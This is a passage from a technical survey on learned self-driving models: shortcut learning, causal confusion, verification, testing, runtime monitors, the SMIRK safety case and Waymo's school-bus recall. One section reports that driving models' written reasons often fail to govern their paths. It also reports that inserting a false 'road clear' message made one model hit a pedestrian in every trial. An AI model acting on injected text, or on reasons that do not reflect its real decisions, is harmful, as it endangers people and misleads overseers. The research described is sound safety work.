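A shortcut is a rule based on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Jaeger and colleagues found one in nearly all the leading CARLA models of the time. These models receive their route as a series of target points, on average 30 metres apart, each in the centre of a lane. The expert's path always passes through these points, so steering straight towards the next one is usually right.

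To measure how much this mattered, they trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". The first completed 84% of its routes and never strayed from them, while the second completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre. They then forced the car out of its lane, a situation absent from the training data, and the planned path led towards the nearest target point. Steering towards the target point returns a drifting car to its lane, but when the next point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and drives into the oncoming lane.

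In one such scene, TransFuser also output a fairly accurate map of the road, but its path did not follow the map. The researchers suspected that the cause was a step in the network that averages its features and so discards their positions. Replacing that step with one that keeps the positions raised route completion from 84% to 93% and roughly halved collisions with fixed objects. This required no new data or labels.

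Perception models use shortcuts too. Parked cars in CARLA normally face a standard direction, and Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the same types of car to unusual angles. TransFuser++ and another model, HiP-AD, often predicted the standard angle anyway. They had probably learned to infer a parked car's direction from its position beside the road, when they should have used its visible shape. In other scenes the researchers replaced pedestrians with animals. Both detectors were more likely to trigger the right response to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, and HiP-AD tended to place its bounding box around the animal's legs.

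All these tests change one cue and keep the rest of the scene the same. *Fail2Drive* contains 100 pairs of routes, and both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, so a difference in score can be traced to the changed cue. As with generated test scenes, though, someone has to think of the right cue to change.

### Consequences mistaken for causes

Some misleading cues result from the driver's own decisions. Suppose the camera's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian keeps braking for a second or two, so in nearly every frame with the light on, the correct action is to brake. A model can learn to use the light as its cue to brake. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model never starts braking. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts this model with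 a better one that responds to the pedestrian.

This is called causal confusion, a term from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which showed that giving a model more information can make it imitate worse. Covering the dashboard would improve the driving, because the model would then have to use the road. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes the correlation to a common cause. The hazard leads to both the braking and the light, and the model learns the link between those two.

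A car's own speed can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and records ten frames per second. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right for 299 of the 300 frames and fails only when the car pulls away. A model that follows this rule may stop at its first red light and never move again. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues observed this inertia problem in 2019 in models that imitated an expert driver, and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposed a causal learning method to address it. In the related copycat problem, a model that receives its recent history learns to repeat its last action.

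De Haan and colleagues resolve the confusion by intervening. They find out which cues matter by letting the model act or by asking the expert what to do in chosen situations. An engineer can check for inertia more simply by taking a frame with a green light and a clear road and changing only the speed input from 0 to 10 km/h. If the plan switches from waiting to driving, the speed reading is controlling it.

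Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work denied that it is and blamed feedback, in which the model's own actions take it into situations unlike those in the recordings. Either way, the model needs corrections in the situations its own driving produces, so the dispute has limited practical importance for someone building a car.

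### Small errors that grow

Feedback also causes trouble when a model has no misleading cues to learn from. An imitation model trains on situations that a competent driver reached. If it drifts 20 centimetres off course, its next camera image differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so its next error is likely to be larger. PDM-Open, discussed in the previous section, left the road this way.

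Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a bound on the damage in 2010. Let each wrong step cost at most 1, let ε be the average probability of an error per step in situations the expert reached, and let T be the number of steps. If every error costs one step and has no further effect, the expected added cost is εT. If an error can spoil everything after it, the guarantee is only

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + εT²,

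where J is the expected total cost of a drive. Take ε = 0.001 and T = 600, which is one minute at ten decisions per second. The model makes 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 errors on average, so errors that don't spread add a cost of about 0.6. Each error could instead spoil up to 600 steps, which gives 0.6 × 600 = 360.

The bound describes the worst case, where all the risk of error is at the start. If the risk is the same at every step and the car never recovers from its first error, the expected cost is about 149, and the chance of an error within the minute is 45%. The error rate on recordings is 0.001 in all these cases, so it can't show whether a car recovers from its mistakes. A team has to let the model drive in closed loop to find out.

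Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo encountered this problem with ChauffeurNet, a planner they described in 2018. Imitation alone did not produce good enough driving, even with about 30 million examples. To teach the model to recover, they added artificial examples in which the car starts out of position and the correct path leads back. They also added losses for collisions and for leaving the road, because recordings of good drivers contain hardly any examples of either. They hid the car's past motion in some examples, which kept the model from simply continuing it.

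Jaeger and colleagues tested a similar remedy by adding a second simulated camera that shifted and rotated at random, and correcting the path labels to match. On their improved version of TransFuser, this cut collisions with fixed objects from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. The version that received commands did not complete more of its routes as a result. They also explained why leading CARLA models had seemed immune to compounding error without such training. The models had another fault, steering at target points, which hid the compounding error by bringing the cars back to the centre of the lane every 30 metres or so.

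### Unfamiliar scenes

A car can also meet a new road scene without having made an error. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models on original routes and changed versions of them. The models' success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. The success rate of a rule-based planner with full information about the scene fell by less than 2%, so the changed routes were still drivable.

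The four strongest models coped fairly well when the change gave them an unfamiliar reason to slow down, such as an animal in the road. Their combined score for safety and success fell by only 7.2% on average. It fell by 34% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by 54% when they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as waiting at a road that lorries had blocked completely. On the blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT's score there fell by almost 70% even though the model received the true position of every object, so better perception would not have helped it.

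In the most extreme scene, a large wall stood across the road, and the models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. In four cases out of five the wall carried a photograph of a road, and some models planned to drive into the picture. A score of zero means that the models also failed at the plain brick wall, so the photograph can't fully explain the failures. TransFuser++ failed too, despite its lidar.

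These models gave no usable signal of uncertainty, and they had not learned to stop when uncertainty was high. A later section covers software that tries to detect unfamiliar input during driving. Some of the weakness may come from the CARLA simulator, which reuses a small set of objects and scenarios, so models trained on real roads may generalise better. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator, though they consider robustness there necessary for robustness on the road.

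### Whether stated reasons explain the driving

In another of these scenes, a group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane. SimLingo, a model that can describe its driving in words, hit them in 87% of its drives. Its commentary often described a car or cyclist that did not exist.

SimLingo is a vision-language-action model. Many such models generate written reasons before they output a path. If those reasons determined the path, engineers could find out what a model had learned by reading them instead of running experiments. This would require the path to match the stated reasons and also depend on them.

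*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested what a driving model depends on by withholding information during training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, with camera images and a text that gave the car's speed, recent path and route. The version that used images and wrote out reasons scored 92.4 in closed-loop driving, and a version that did neither scored 92.5. Without the text, the score fell to 79.2. The task covered only three seconds of driving, so the models had little need for camera images, as in the earlier nuScenes tests of planners without cameras.

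They also altered the text given to trained models. When they mirrored the car's recent path, turning a move to the left into a move to the right, the plan switched direction too. In every case they inspected, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, gave a less clear answer. Song and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each new word draws on earlier parts of the input and output. In the last layer, while the model was writing its path, 27% of the attention went to the text about the car's motion and route, 19% to the written reasons and under 2% to the images. When the researchers replaced the stated decision with a contradictory one from another scene, in a closely related version of the model, the score barely changed. The 19% therefore does not establish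 that the reasons influenced the path, because attention shows only where a model could be getting information, and researchers have to change that information to test whether it matters.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured both agreement and dependence in existing models. They counted how often the path ended on the side that the model's reasons had named. They then reversed the stated decision and measured how far the path moved, beyond the effect of a harmless rewording. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. These are their results on real driving recordings from NVIDIA:

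| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Path moves when the decision is reversed | Path moves when cameras are blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's stated reasons usually matched its path but hardly affected it, presumably because both came from the same inputs. Alpamayo-1.5's reasons had more effect on its path, but they predicted whether the car would go left or right no better than chance. Part of that mismatch may come from the test, which would count a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend as contradicting its reason, because the bend still takes it to the right of its original heading.

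Manalu and colleagues also made counterfactual scenes by erasing from the images the object that a model had given as its reason. The model's new reasons never mentioned the erased object, which is encouraging, but its new path did not always match the manoeuvre given in those reasons.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a similar split in *VLADriveBench*. ORION, another such model, had the best agreement between words and speed of the three they tested. When they inserted one of ORION's own braking explanations at every step of a drive on an empty road, the planned path became shorter at 82% of steps. Shuffling the explanation's words into nonsense still shortened the path at 81% of steps, and repeating the word "depicts" had a stronger effect. The text influenced the driving, but through some learned pattern unrelated to its meaning.

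Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text describing a car ahead when the road was empty, the model drove 20 metres less in six seconds. This responsiveness is also a hazard, because a model whose reasons control its path can also act on wrong reasons. With a pedestrian near the kerb and an inserted message that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the message. The false message had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The tests were run in CARLA, where the images differ from those in Alpamayo's training, so the text probably had more influence than it would on real roads.

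### Training reasons and actions to agree

Training can raise the measured agreement if the reward includes it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports an agreement score of 0.62 after supervised training. Rewarding only the quality of the written reasons improved the reasons but lowered agreement to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85 and brought the paths closer to the human driver's. Agreement by itself did little for safety. The rate of close encounters with other road users stayed at about 6% until the researchers added a safety reward, which cut it to 3.7%.

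That 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the near-chance results for the Alpamayo models. NVIDIA ran its experiment on a much smaller version and counted both speed and steering. Many of the decisions it scored probably involved no sideways movement, so the overall score could be high even if agreement on left and right was poor. The reward and the score also seem to use the same kind of matching rule, which makes the score less independent than it looks. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did nothing to connect the model's reasons to its path, but their reward covered only position, speed and format.

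A model's path can match its final decision even when the reasons given for that decision make no sense. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore checked consistency at every step, from the scene to its description, the justification, the decision and the path. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, every step was consistent in 27.7% of cases after supervised training. A reward for matching the human's path raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward from a critic trained to detect inconsistencies raised it to 61.4%, while the average path error grew by about 4%. The language model Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

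They then used an image generator to add hazards to 66 scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and vehicles coming the wrong way. The model trained with the critic gave both a fitting reason and a fitting path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with about 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is roughly five scenes versus three, which is too small to show that the training helped. All the models did badly, though none had trained on generated images. *Commit2Drive* (2026) observes that developers who want guaranteed limits on a model's behaviour still rely mainly on rule-based checks outside the model.

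### How far scale and pretraining help

Larger models and more data improve predictions. In NVIDIA's experiments, increasing model size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters cut the error of the best of six predicted paths by 11%. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 2 million video segments cut it by 14%, with nearly all of that gain reached by 500,000 segments. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the larger data sets might have helped more with longer training.

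The clearest progress is on compounding error, where developers no longer have to rely on imitation alone. *DriveZero* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train models beyond human demonstrations. Its largest camera-based model was the first end-to-end model to beat the recorded human driver on NAVSIM's standard test. After training on more data, it also achieved the best results in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, without further training. But a model can still score well on a benchmark by using a shortcut. *Driving on Memory* (2026) measures how well a model can perform using stored information about a place, without seeing the current traffic.

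Pretraining on large collections of images and text has helped models with unfamiliar scenes less than one might expect. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, had the best score of the sensor-based models on familiar *Fail2Drive* routes, but its score fell 23% on the changed ones, compared with about 16% for TransFuser++ and about 15% for HiP-AD. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, still relied on text about the car's motion. When Song and colleagues gave it a slightly false velocity, it described the scene correctly but planned a path that matched the false velocity. GPT-4o is old by late 2026, and newer models may do better.

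*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* calls causal confusion a persistent hazard of imitation learning, because each case has so far needed either its own fix or costly expert corrections while the model is running. It also describes a case in which copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

For underspecification and shortcuts, the variety of the data probably matters more than the amount. All three rules for changing lanes would still fit the data equally well after adding a million more CARLA roadworks with both a sign and cones, but a few hundred sites with the sign or the cones missing would start to distinguish the rules.

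## Testing a model that has no complete specification

A team that knows which shortcuts its model uses still has to decide whether the model drives well enough to release. The specification is only partial, so the checks the team can run depend on which parts of the intended behaviour someone has written down.

### What a verifier can prove

A verifier is software that proves a statement about every input in a set, including those nobody has tested. The most common such statement is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an image x₀ if f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which no pixel differs from its value in x₀ by more than a small distance ε.

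There are far too many such images to test one by one, so verifiers calculate with ranges. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes a method called bound propagation. The verifier starts with the range of each pixel and works out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. Most neurons apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the range of the final output stays within a safe limit, the property holds for every image in the set.

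For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates that the output lies between 0 and 2, but the output never exceeds 1 because one term is always zero. If the safe limit is 1.5, the verifier fails to prove a property that is true. It can then split the input range at zero. The same term is zero throughout each half, so the upper bound falls to 1 and the proof succeeds. Real verifiers use tighter bounds, but these can still be too wide, though never too narrow, so real verifiers also split the problem. Large networks may need a vast number of splits.

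Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that 13 tools attempted this year. These are the ones closest to driving, along with the largest network:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not change the class |
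| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changing every pixel by up to 15 brightness steps does not change the sign |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | Changing every pixel by one brightness step in 255 does not change the class |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Moving the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre does not change the class |

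The competition also included a cut-down object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tools had to verify that at least one of its boxes would keep finding the same object. A tool that ran out of time on a problem scored nothing for it, so the tools may not have solved all these problems. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The 7-billion-parameter driving model from the previous section is about 100,000 times their size and about 50 times the size of VGG-16.

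### Proving something about driving

Ghalan and colleagues applied bound propagation to four small steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons. The networks steered a simulated car at 20 mph on a highway and an arterial road. On each road, one network had trained only on clear images and the other also on fog, night and low sun. At points along the route the simulator drew the same view twice, for example clear and foggy, and the researchers blended the two:

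x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has one unknown per view, the strength of the fog, instead of thousands of pixels, and it can cover every strength at once. It calculates an upper limit on how much the fog can change the network's steering compared with the clear view. The researchers averaged this limit over the route and compared it with the largest steady steering error the car could tolerate without leaving its lane.

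On the highway, the verdicts matched the test drives in all six cases with a disturbance. The researchers had used highway drives to set the tolerance, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. On the arterial road, four of six verdicts matched. In the other two cases, fog and night, the verifier did not certify a network that had stayed in its lane, because the proof allows for the worst possible pattern of disturbance, which can vary from one point to the next.

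The network trained on clear images left its lane on the arterial road in low sun on every lap. Its calculated steering bias was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at 60% strength. Ghalan and colleagues use the 60% figure to explain the failure, but the laps used full strength, where the network met the criterion. The criterion therefore seems to have missed the failure.

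The reason may be that the verifier averages steering error over 133 points, about 1.6 seconds apart. Errors of ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring points would add only 0.15 of the tolerance to the average, yet they could take the car out of its lane. The researchers first judged each network by its worst single frame, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly.

A deeper limit is that the proof compares the network's steering only with its own output in clear conditions, so it doesn't show that the steering is correct. A network that always steered straight ahead would pass in any fog, even though it would leave the road on a bend. Proofs of local robustness have the same limit. If a detector mistakes a woman in a wheelchair for background, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake in every nearby image.

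Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, conclude that robustness around individual inputs does not support a claim that the whole system is robust. They think some vision components may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety, but are more hopeful about planning. A planner's inputs have a known meaning if they are positions and speeds, so someone can write a rule such as "if a pedestrian is ten metres ahead, brake" and try to prove that the planner follows it.

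One competition benchmark also makes it possible to specify correct behaviour on images, by attaching an image generator to the network. The combined model takes as input the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and the property to prove is that the network's distance estimate stays close to the input distance. The correct answer is therefore known for each image, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

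### The arithmetic of failure-free hours

Statistical testing needs no account of what the network should do in each image. Someone only has to recognise a dangerous failure when it happens. Suppose such failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving n hours without one is e^(−λn). Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any λ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

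e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Testing against BMW's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour therefore requires about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without a failure. That would take one vehicle about 34,000 years of driving day and night, or a fleet of 1,000 cars 82 years at ten hours a day. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

The result holds only for the version of the software that drove those hours. If the company updates the software every month, each version accumulates about 300,000 hours, which supports a bound of 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the target. Earlier hours remain partly relevant if engineers can show that a change has limited effects. They can sometimes show this for hand-written code, but retraining can alter parameters throughout a network.

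Simulation is the most common way to test such a model, because thousands of simulated cars can drive at once. However, a test without failures bounds the failure rate only in the simulator, and applying that bound to the road needs separate justification. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that failed after learning a pattern specific to one scenario in the CARLA simulator. In that scenario, a parked car pulls out, and the arrangement of parked cars occurs nowhere else, so the planner learned to slow down before the car moved. The car's departure depends on the approaching vehicle's speed. When the planner slowed too early, the car pulled out later, and the planner wrongly planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

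Importance sampling saves hours by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and correcting for this afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability over N tests is

(1/N) Σ fail(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously close once in 10,000 hours. If a planner handles 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a failure, its failure probability per cut-in is below 3/30,000, or 10⁻⁴. The hourly rate from this cause is then below 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. But this one cause could use up the entire budget, and the calculation needs a good estimate of how often cut-ins happen. A situation that nobody included in the test adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

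Testers who only want to find faults do not need the weights. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that focuses on near-failures. The researchers used distance, speed and time to collision to predict which encounters would become failures. They caught 64% to 86% of the failures in every scenario but one. Only 12% to 41% of the encounters they flagged became failures. This kind of search can find many faults efficiently, but its failure count does not show how often the system would fail on the road.

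The third reply is to build the argument from components, as BMW does with its three sensors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) combines failure rates for perception and the driving policy into an accident probability. The risk depended almost entirely on how often the policy fails after perception has detected a hazard correctly and in time, a rate the researchers assumed to be between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Perception mattered less because they assumed that it rarely fails and that, when it does, an accident still requires the policy to fail too. The second assumption needs evidence, because a policy that never receives a pedestrian's position will probably fail nearly every time. Bloomfield and colleagues advise against assuming that failures are independent and recommend measuring how they correlate.

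In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle proposes a related approach that combines statistical guarantees for the learned parts with the system's architecture and physical limits on motion. This could reduce the hours of testing needed, because physically impossible cases, such as a pedestrian crossing three lanes in a tenth of a second, don't have to be tested.

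### Deciding whether an answer is right

A test oracle is whatever testers use to decide whether a result is right or wrong. Checking for collisions is an easy oracle in a simulator, but it doesn't catch a car that brakes for no reason or passes a cyclist too closely. Testers without a full specification need other ways to judge those cases.

One way to test a model that has no complete specification is to check relations between its outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepTest, a tool that transforms road images and flags driving networks whose outputs violate an expected relation. For example, adding light rain to an image should barely change the steering. A network whose steering doesn't depend on the camera image would also pass that test, so a relation that requires the output to change is more informative.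 If a tester inserts a pedestrian into the car's lane, for instance, the planned speed should fall.

Another tool, DeepXplore, searches for images on which similar driving networks disagree. A person still has to decide which network, if any, is wrong. The method also misses errors that all the networks share, as does comparing retrained copies of one model.

Comparing a model's plan with a driver's path can count safe alternatives as errors, as open-loop testing does. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares planned positions three seconds ahead with an expert's. The plan was more than a metre ahead of or behind the expert's position in 79.2% of frames, and more than a metre to the side in 31.5%. Many of these are probably harmless differences in timing. Comparing outcomes, such as whether a careful driver would have avoided the same crash, is closer to what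 designers intend.

Testers can also build situations whose right answer they know in advance. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) uses obstacles that either leave room for the car or block it. Its measure, decision accuracy, averages the share of passable cases that the car completes cleanly and the share of blocked cases in which it stops. A car that never moves scores 0.5. BridgeDrive, a learned driving model, scored 0.26, the lowest of any driving model tested, although it had the fourth-highest conventional driving score. Geometry determines the right answer in these tests, so nobody needs to define good driving. The method can't judge whether a car should have let someone merge, because that depends on more than geometry.

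### Monitors for unfamiliar input

Some checks can continue while the car drives. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether the car's input resembles the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats this detector as only one part of monitoring, which should also cover the sensors, data flow, and the model's response time and outputs.

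Predictions of where other road users will go can be checked moments later against where they went. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the prediction error and raises an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. Designers must choose between faster alarms and fewer false ones.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that, with advance information about how errors behave in unfamiliar conditions, such a monitor took 8.2 time steps to raise an alarm. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar case higher than a random normal one, was 0.95. Without that information, the delay rose to 12.4 steps and AUROC fell to 0.895, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a car at 30 m/s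 travels about 13 metres during the extra delay.

False alarms limit what a car can do with a warning. *SRP* (2026) compares monitors for end-to-end models at a false-alarm rate below 5% of frames. At 5%, an hour of driving would include three minutes of false alarms. If one frame in 10,000 precedes a real failure, even a monitor that catches every failure would flag about 500 harmless frames for each dangerous one. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the car only slows slightly, but not if it brakes hard.

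The audit of monitors found that the novelty of an image was also of almost no use in predicting planning errors. A monitor trained on examples of the planner's errors did much better under one definition of failure, but a simpler method predicted sideways errors better. The route command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. A monitor can therefore score well largely by detecting that the car is turning.

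A missed pedestrian is a particularly hard case because the planner receives no sign that anyone is missing. *TRIM* (2026) looks for such misses in the detector's internal activity over several frames, which worked better than using one frame. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) instead places hypothetical objects in the scene to find where a real one would change the plan, then directs perception there. This recovered 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists that the first pass had missed. With this method, the car found the object it needed to brake for in 92.3% of the nuScenes frames that required braking, up from 84.8%.

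### Limits on what the planner may do

Engineers can restrict the learned planner's commands instead of judging whether it is likely to be wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the Simplex architecture, the basis of the two-layer design mentioned earlier, switches to a simpler, verified controller when safety conditions are at risk. Other designs keep the learned planner in control but correct its commands. Engineers can check either kind of safety envelope with ordinary methods because they wrote its rules.

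*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds five such rules to end-to-end models. The rules draw on the RSS distance formula and a simple model of cornering, and each limits throttle, brake or steering. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the closest safe command. Task success rose by 15% without retraining.

The guard works with any model that exposes its scene signals, but it depends on those signals being right. If the model has not detected a pedestrian, the distance rule has no distance to check. A separate radar or lidar reduces this dependence but adds its own false alarms. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the safety layer used lane information from the learned layer to determine that some falsely detected obstacles were outside the car's lane. It then eased off the throttle in many cases where it would otherwise have braked hard. This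 reduced needless stops but made the safety layer more dependent on learned perception.

### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Borg and colleagues published its complete safety case, which they built with the AMLAS method from 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. Its operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. When radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a trained detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then compares the detected object with the training data, and hand-written rules reject impossible cases such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes fully if the detector finds a pedestrian and the detection passes both checks.

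The monitor guards against ghost braking, which means braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The team tested it on images of people and shapes that it had kept out of training:

| Within 80 metres | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detections per 100 images (limit 0.1) | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The monitor removed 93% of the false detections and 1.8% of the correct ones. The detector met the limit on false detections only with the monitor, which also caused 2,762 more misses, all within 50 metres. The miss rate within that range was still about 3%, below the permitted 7%.

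The safety case also reports results separately for the businesswoman, child and male construction worker in the test data. The monitor added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the construction worker. Its training data contained two men and a woman in business or casual clothes, so work clothes probably registered as unfamiliar. SMIRK does not brake for an object it has rejected as unfamiliar, and it never reassesses that object.

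This design is defensible for driver assistance, because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do little about sudden ghost braking. In a driverless car, the same design would leave people who look unusual unprotected.

Another requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences had more misses than that, which exceeds the 1% that the written requirement allows. The results table lists this as a pass because it uses a limit of 3%.

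Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations by pairwise coverage, and 13 with simple shapes. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity for every pedestrian and never for a shape. The car still hit two pedestrians who started 15 and 20 metres away, one of them while it was moving at almost full speed, because it had no room to stop. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, braking correctly in all of them would only show that the failure rate is below about 11%.

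### Whether vehicle-level evidence is enough

Both sides of this dispute can cite SMIRK's results. Most of the false detections that got past the monitor were distant children whose boxes fitted badly. These count as detector errors, but braking for the children would be right. Someone who cares only whether the car brakes when it should can reasonably call the detector's score a distraction. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which fed artificial perception errors into a simulated vehicle, supports this view. Missed detections and blind regions were most strongly associated with harm, and errors were more dangerous when they persisted, which a score on single frames cannot show.

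But the vehicle-level tests missed the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked at once in all four. The component test contained more than 67,000 images of him, enough to expose the pattern. Ghalan and colleagues cite Koopman and Wagner's 2018 argument that vehicle-level testing alone can't provide the confidence needed for deployment, and the figure of 34,000 vehicle-years supports it. Fleet crash statistics eventually provide more evidence, but only after release.

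When vehicle-level and component-level evidence conflict, the vehicle-level evidence should decide, because the designers' intent concerns what the car does to people. Before release, however, teams have too little vehicle-level evidence to find failures that affect one kind of pedestrian in a few per cent of frames, so they also need component requirements. As with lane centring, these requirements need not assume a separate detector. A team with an end-to-end model can replay thousands of recorded approaches to construction workers and require that the planned speed falls in time.

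## Correcting behaviour after release

By October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week on public roads, enough to meet many situations that nobody had tested. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the road safety agency NHTSA and remedy it. Waymo owns the cars it recalls and usually fixes them by sending new software, often before it files the report. Waymo writes these short reports itself and does not say in them whether the functions at fault were learned or written by hand. Hand-written code could have produced any of the reported faults.

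### Driving on past a stopped school bus

The law on school buses is unusually clear. In Texas, a driver approaching a school bus showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident but rates the likelihood of earlier ones as high, given how far the fleet had driven.

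Waymo explained the cause in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

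Both duties are reasonable, and they conflict only when the software decides that a stopped car is in the way. The software misjudged the situation, which looks like a performance insufficiency in prediction, and it gave that judgement priority over the duty to stay stopped. That priority was a specification insufficiency if the designers chose it or never considered the case. NHTSA's published report doesn't establish whether either was true, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

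Waymo changed the ranking so that a car no longer puts clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus. It does not mention fixing the predictions. If it could fix only one, the ranking was the better choice, because a car with the right ranking stays stopped even when the prediction is wrong.

Waymo's monitoring detected an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue the fix before the next scheduled release. The rollout began on 5 November and had reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

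### What happened after the fix

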